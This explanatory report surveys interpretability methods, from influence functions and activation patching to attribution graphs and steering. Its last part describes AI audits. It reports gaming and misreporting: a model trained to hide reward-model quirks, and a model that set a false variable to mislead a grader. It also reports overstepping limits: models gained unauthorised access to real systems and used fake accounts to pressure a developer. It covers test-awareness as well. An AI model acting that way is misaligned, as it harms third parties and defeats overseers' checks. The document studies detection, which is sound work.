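The counterfactual question for training data is whether the model would have written "Yes" if its training data had lacked a certain web page. Answering this directly means training the model again without the page, and then once more for every other page. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. If $z$ is one of $n$ training examples, $z'$ is the output in question and $L$ is the loss, removing $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

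$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z')^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$ estimates how the weights would change if $z$ were removed from the training data, and its dot product with $\nabla L(z')$ estimates the resulting change in the output's loss. If the result is positive, removing $z$ would make the output less likely.

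Suppose training sets a model's single weight to 5, the average of the three training examples 2, 4 and 9. For a squared-error loss, the formula predicts that removing the 9 would lower the weight to 3.67, but the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The prediction is wrong because the formula is based on a tiny change, and removing one of three examples is a large one. With thousands of examples, this error nearly disappears.

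The formula also introduces error in a language model because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train for that long. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This function describes roughly how the finished weights would shift if further training removed the example's contribution while keeping the model's predictions close to its current ones.

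The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with about $10^{21}$ entries for a model with 32 billion parameters. Researchers replace it with a simpler approximation and compress the gradients. They still need to compute a gradient for every training example they want to score.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three such approximations by retraining. They removed all the training sentences with a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test cases that the original model got right and the second got wrong. For each case, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, to isolate the property, and counted how many of the top ten had it.

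For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property, compared with at most 51% for two other kinds of grammar, 30% for reflexive pronouns, and 35% for facts such as the capital of Poland. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence function on facts.

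Some of the apparent misses may be correct. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", but the retraining didn't test this because it removed only sentences with the target property. Other results look like artefacts. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten results for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their gradient scaling, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

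The retraining also showed how redundant training data can be. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts its data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. Since the model's answer often stayed correct without all these sentences, removing just one will rarely change it.

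These models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Such figures don't directly measure how accurately a method identifies the causes of an output. The same problem affects a benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023), which gives a method credit for finding texts that express the same fact as the output, whether or not the model learned the fact from them.

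The choice of attribution method matters if writers seek payment for the use of their work. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their preferred claim, and that one type of method may give an incomplete picture.

### Matching text in the training data

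Searching the training data for identical wording takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's open models with all the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 42 comparisons instead of trillions.

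OLMoTrace finds the longest match in the training data starting at each token of the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the phrases whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by relevance. The main steps took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

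Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the documents aren't necessarily causes of the output. A phrase such as "within 30 days of delivery" appears in so many shop policies that the model would almost certainly have learned it without any one of them. A document can also influence an output without sharing its wording, such as by stating the same fact in another language. Small changes can also hide a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on pieces longer than 15 tokens, because every new name broke up the match.

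Suppose the shop used one of these OLMo models and traced the original answer, "Yes, you can return the kettle for a full refund." OLMoTrace would probably highlight a phrase such as "for a full refund", because it favours long and unusual matches. It would not highlight "Yes", the word the engineer wants to explain.

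## What inside the model causes an output

The shop's engineer can change the prompt to show that the chatbot's answer depends on the delivery date, but she still won't know which heads, neurons or features the answer depends on. She has to change activations while the model is running to find out. Activations from a second prompt are good replacements because the model itself produces them.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

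Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching one from another run and measures the change in output. The two prompts should differ in a single fact. With invented numbers, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. In the clean run, she gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and saves all the activations. The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" comes to 3.
2. In the altered run, she gives it "The key to the cabinet", and the difference is −2.
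3. She repeats the altered run, but replaces the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer 10 with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there, and the difference is now 1.5.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the swap closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.7$$

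A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

Some swaps succeed trivially. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the second word, so swapping the activation there turns the altered run into the clean one. After the last layer, the model reads its prediction from the final position alone, so a swap at "cabinet" has to succeed. The layers in between are more informative:

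| Swap made | Recovery at "keys" | Recovery at "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After layer 8 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| After layer 10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| After the last layer | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, most of the information about number moves from "keys" to "cabinet" in layers 9 and 10. The researcher can then swap the output of each head in those two layers to find which heads copy this information.

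The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Both of these prompts need a verb next, so a head that detects the need for a verb has nearly the same output in both runs, and swapping that output has little effect. The prompts also have to lead to different answers. The faulty chatbot would write "Yes" whether the kettle arrived 20 or 40 days ago, so that pair gives no difference in answers to trace. If the chatbot refuses at 400 days, the engineer could compare 40 days with 400.

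### Restoring an answer and destroying it

Putting a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, given everything the two runs have in common. Putting an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer.

Restoring a head and destroying it can give different results. Suppose two heads both copy "plural" to "cabinet", and either is enough for the model to choose "are". Restoring one head gives a recovery of 1, but destroying one does no damage, so only the restoring test detects them. If the model instead needs both heads, because one supplies the subject's number and the other marks which noun is the subject, only the destroying test detects them. Destroying either head makes the model answer wrongly, but restoring one alone has no effect. The same differences appear when testing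 sentences in a prompt that repeat or complement each other.

Ablation also tests whether an activation is necessary, but it doesn't need a second run. The researcher has to choose a replacement for the missing activation. Zero is a poor choice if a head's output is always close to 5, because later layers may rely on that constant. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over similar texts, so it removes only what varies from one text to the next.

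### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study of a circuit, tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

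Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible, working backwards from the logits. Path patching changes only one head's direct contribution to chosen later components and keeps the original outputs of the heads in between, whereas ordinary patching changes everything that depends on the head's output. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

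The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last word, "to", other heads pick up this information and use it to steer attention away from "John".
3. Also at "to", three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Step 1 includes induction heads, but here they supply a position instead of copying the next word. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to reduce the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

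Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, which is their measure of faithfulness. The 26 heads are not a complete explanation, because the feed-forward layers all stayed in place and the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

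Faithfulness also can't show whether a circuit leaves something out. A smaller circuit without several of these heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the circuit of 26. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their scores. The scores were similar for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

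Wang and colleagues tracked by hand which heads matter at which word. Some automatic methods can't make that distinction, because they have to include a connection at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each position separately and finds circuits with a better balance between size and faithfulness. Luger and colleagues found that one head can have several functions, which is a reason to distrust names like "name mover".

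### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, because other heads took over. Of the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation, four already behaved much like name movers, and one normally seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

When a researcher ablates one component, later components may compensate for it. This is called self-repair, and it makes a cause look unimportant. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, but later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is ablated, the ablation lowers the difference by only 0.2, a tenth of what the head contributed in the ordinary run. Similarly, a killer's shot causes the victim's death even if an accomplice was ready to shoot the victim had the killer missed.

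A researcher can detect self-repair by ablating the head while holding the other heads' outputs at their original values. In the example, the difference now falls by the full 2.0. A large gap between the two measurements shows that the model compensates for the missing head. The drawback is that the model would never produce this combination of outputs itself.

Ablating heads in groups also helps, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups of any size, so nobody can test every group.

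Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They didn't know whether backup heads also appear on other tasks. Kamath and colleagues' experiment with "Aunt Sally" suggests that they do, since later heads apparently compensated there too. Rescaling can also partly compensate for a removed head, even without backup heads. If removing a head's output shortens the residual stream from 10 to 8, the model's rescaling step makes everything that remains count 1.25 times as much.

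### Building an attribution graph

Patching tests one suspected cause at a time, while an attribution graph shows many of the steps that led to one output on one prompt, using features as the steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building these graphs.

It starts with a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the feed-forward layers. These are cross-layer transcoders, so a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

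$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} f_k\, W_d^{k \to \ell}$$

Here $f_k$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $k$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the estimated output of the feed-forward network at layer $\ell$. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The replacement model is a rough copy. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had left out prompts where the original was very confident or wrong. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the actual output minus the estimate:

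$$e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$$

They also freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt. Adding back the unexplained difference guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on the input of another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

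$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and the weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. Suppose the word "state" contributes another 0.7 and an error term 0.3. The total input to "Texas" is then 3, so the graph attributes two-thirds of it to "Dallas" and a tenth to something unknown. Error terms have no incoming edges, so an observer can't trace them back any further.

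Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers turn the edges into each target into positive shares that add up to 1, and collect these in a matrix $N$. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "say Austin" features supply 60% of the input to the logit for "Austin", and "Texas" features supply half of the input to the "say Austin" features and 10% of the logit's input directly. The influence of the "Texas" features on the logit is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand.

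### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state first, or by using a learned association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

The graph contains both a longer route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a more direct one. In the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate features that make the model name a capital. Together with the "Texas" features, these activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".

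The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer named a capital.

For a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Disrupting the computation could change the answer, but disruption alone is very unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had chosen.

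The "California" features might still promote the word "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. A researcher could test this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the features represent the state, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed stronger activation than the others, so those features may fit the circuit less naturally.

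### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion. They also note that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission makes a graph essentially useless.

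Error terms can also hide the important steps. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

A graph contains only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. For example, the model has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about an unknown person, an observer has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

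The replacement model may also reach the right activations by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the two mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness and tested it by perturbing features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. One layer after a perturbation, the two models' responses had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The errors then grew from layer to layer, so short links in a graph are more credible than long chains.

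Even labels that look obvious can be wrong. On the prompt 36 + 59, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Later work has addressed some of these limits. Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention scores, which helps with the "Aunt Sally" example. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides open software for building graphs and testing them by intervention. Its developers tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates part of the interpretation, but its evidence covers only short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B. It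 doesn't model attention either.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains new language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few dozen connections, so circuits should be easier to follow. This method doesn't explain existing models, which have thousands of connections per neuron.

### Steering as a causal test

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. If adding a vector for "annoyed customer" makes the chatbot promise more refunds, the vector's direction can influence the decision to promise a refund. The test doesn't show whether that direction was active when the chatbot answered the question about the kettle, so the engineer has to check that separately.

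Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, combine the two checks. They compare a model before and after training that caused unexpected misbehaviour, and select the dictionary features whose activity changed most. They then steer the model with each of these features, sample many answers and have a language model grade them. A feature that changed during training but can't produce the misbehaviour is a less likely cause.

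The token position at which steering works can also help explain an output. In a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. If the edit simply made "green" more likely wherever it was applied, it should also have worked closer to the end of the line. This is good evidence for planning in that poem, though they found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

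### DISCOVER: editing one part of a structure

Most features represent the presence of something, such as "cats". But adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the model must also encode each word's role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for this encoding in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* and use it to edit activations.

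The formula combines a vector $f_i$ for each word with a vector $r_i$ for its role:

$$x \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose 1 represents "cats", 2 represents "dogs", (1, 0) represents the subject role and (0, 1) represents the object role. If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1). $W$ and $b$ convert the result into the model's activation space.

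Their method, DISCOVER, fits these vectors to a model's activations. McCoy and colleagues tested it most extensively on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using six tasks: arithmetic, logic, computer code and three ways of rewriting sentences. They first replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer with the formula's values. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

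They then changed individual parts. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. To turn the 3 into an 8, which should change the answer to −34, they subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position" wherever the formula predicted a trace of the number. This kind of edit succeeded in 97.8% of cases. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject succeeded in 98% of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase succeeded in 89.2%. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

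Several controls make this result more convincing:

- **Other roles.** McCoy and colleagues tried formulas with different sets of roles. Giving every word the same role worked worse than giving it a role suited to the task. A larger number of roles doesn't explain the success, because in small models trained on lists of letters, a formula with 729 roles did worse than one with 21.
- **Local edits.** Changing only the activations at the edited word worked almost as well when they replaced a word or number, but much worse when they moved one. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word, and its place in the structure across many tokens.
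- **Word order.** On two of the language tasks, edits that followed the sentence's grammar succeeded, while edits that followed only the order of the words mostly failed.
- **New combinations.** They withheld some pairs of word and role when fitting the formula, then tested it on those pairs. If the model stored every pair separately, the formula could only guess where the unfamiliar words belong, and with three such words it would be right one time in six. It did substantially better on every task except arithmetic.

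The edits show how GPT-OSS stores the numbers 3 and −4, but not how it multiplies them. The formula has no term that depends on both numbers, so the model still has to multiply them after the edit. McCoy and colleagues don't claim to explain how the model produces or processes these structures. They also had to supply the possible roles, which is feasible for short equations but much harder for ordinary conversation.

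### Does a successful edit show how the model normally works?

An edit can change the output in the predicted way by using a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the output is twice the second plus the third:

| Activation | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
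| Singular subject after the edit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

On ordinary text, the second number is always 0, so only the third affects the output. A researcher believes that "plural" is a direction weighting the first two numbers equally, and patches that direction from the plural run into the singular one. The output changes from −1 to 1, a recovery of 100%, although the model normally uses neither number to tell singular from plural. The reverse swap changes the output from 1 to −1, so a test of necessity would be just as misleading. The researcher could catch this by checking whether the edited activation resembles ordinary ones, because the patch sets the second number to 1, which never happens on real text.

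Swapping a whole activation avoids this error because every number in it comes from the same real run. Edits to single features or directions need more care. In graph experiments, Anthropic's researchers often set features to negative multiples of their normal strength, and usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Both choices make a positive result easier to get. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, to guard against wishful interpretation.

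Another safeguard is to check whether the edit changed the intermediate step as well as the answer. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) measures the two separately on questions about which continent a country is in. An edit can change the model's preference from Africa to Asia without changing the representation of the continent measured at later layers, in which case it may have bypassed the step it was meant to test. The study also compares each edit with random edits to separate a targeted effect from general disruption.

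The Dallas experiment meets these standards fairly well. The "Texas" features were active before any edits, suppressing "Dallas" weakened them, and replacing them made the model output the capital that matched the replacement. The model therefore probably used "Texas" on that prompt. But the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was active too, and the swap doesn't show how much each contributed to the original answer. It also doesn't show that the model works out the state first for every city.

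A proposed mechanism is more credible if it also predicts what the model does when nobody edits its activations. Wang and colleagues' circuit excludes the name that occurs twice, so mentioning Mary a second time should make the model more likely to answer "John". When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the share of cases in which GPT-2 small preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these errors without knowing the circuit. Similarly, if a graph suggests that the chatbot promises refunds because the customer sounds annoyed, the shop's engineer can ask the same question in a friendly tone and see whether the answer changes.

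## How far the methods reach on deployed models

The shop's engineer starts with one wrong answer and looks for its cause, but a developer about to release a model has to look for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers can test whether a method helps find such faults by planting one in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it.

### Finding a planted fault

For Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of this training. The first used invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage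 taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices that the model keeps adding chocolate has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to show that the model has learned that these preferences are a documented flaw of reward models.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the game. Different versions of the agent had different tools for questioning the model, searching its training data and reading its activations. The table shows what happened when the researchers added a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, or a sparse autoencoder:

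| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In a typical case where the agent succeeded without training data, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the response. Some of these descriptions described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

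The last row of the table shows that text alone can be enough. Agents limited to the first stage's data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse; they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there.

An earlier agent, built by Bricken and colleagues, had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model. It failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents, so the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for them. The NLA's training data also lacked the documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the study. Some descriptions named the Oxford study in response to general questions. This helps an auditor who only wants to find the fault, but it is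 weaker evidence that the activation itself contained the information, because the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions could have supplied it.

Earlier work also helped the researchers choose the layer. They trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the paper's general tests, the output included individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to read.

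The result has two other limits. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found. This model also learned its fault from documents that describe it, so it already had a concept of the fault that an NLA could describe. A model may have no such concept for a fault that arises by accident during training.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate behaviour it couldn't explain. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In one case the model answered in Russian when the user mentioned vodka, but that word didn't seem to trigger the switch. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

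Across five such conversations, the descriptions named the right foreign language well before the model wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned the others. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and they found such examples when they searched.

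This is the audit's best-supported finding, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. To show that the examples caused the behaviour, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without them.

One safety test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

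Nobody can compare such a description with what the model represented, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. A language model judged the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

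The researchers first compared tests with real use. In 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, the model counted as aware of being tested in two, both of them conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The researchers then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

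They also steered the model with a vector derived from prompts stating that it was being tested. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This result is less impressive than it sounds because adding the vector puts content about being tested directly into the activations that the NLA then describes.

The comparison with real use avoids this problem, but the counting rule makes small rates hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the share of responses with at least one false flag would be

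$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

With only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate for coding could also be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is not good evidence of awareness.

The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own text did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention of a test didn't refer to testing.

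Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness the model doesn't express, but that the rates are useful only for comparisons. This is fair, since all three checks came out in the predicted direction. The checks don't show whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to suppress the awareness and rerun the safety test. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes researchers doing this with Claude Sonnet. Steering apparently stopped the model from treating the scenario as a test, so they could measure misbehaviour again.

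The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a finding that is harder to confirm. During training, the model was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, which anyone reading the script could see was false. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model meant to mislead whoever graded the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found related behaviour in Opus 4.6, where a reward for even numbers influenced answers without the model mentioning it. This makes the motive more plausible but doesn't confirm it for the script.

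All these results come from Anthropic's own research, and outsiders can't repeat the audit.

### Explaining the security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for more cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Staff discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

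Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An NLA couldn't have replaced this text search, because describing one activation from each transcript, at about 500 tokens per description, would have meant writing 240 billion tokens.

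The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic learned of it about seven months later. NLAs had helped to audit the same model before its release. They can help explain a transcript, but someone has to know which one to examine.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined this incident. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to exit. When it couldn't, it found another organisation's machine, used a password from a file to gain administrator access, and viewed someone's personal information. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79%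 of the time and a real machine that was part of the exercise 21%.

The reasoning and the later answers agree, but both are text from the same model, and answers given months later are weak evidence of what it computed in January. Activations from the original transcript would be a more independent source. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in investigating the incidents, because such work often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

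Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites as causes weak operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient. The claim of motivated reasoning is causal, and reading the transcript can't fully establish it. An investigator could rerun the model from the same point with the task already complete. If the model then recognised the machine as someone else's, the unfinished task probably biased its reasoning.

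The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

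Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations in October, so this case has an outside check that the Opus 4.6 audit lacks. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could reflect better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Text alone can't easily settle this disagreement, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers could use steering to suppress a newer model's representation of being tested. If the model still behaved well, that would support the explanation from training. If it became aggressive, they would also need to try random vectors of the same size, to check whether steering had simply disrupted the model in general.

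### What it costs to record activations

Investigators can rerun a few transcripts slowly, but an operator monitoring a deployed model needs its activations while it is answering customers. The software that runs the model makes them difficult to collect.

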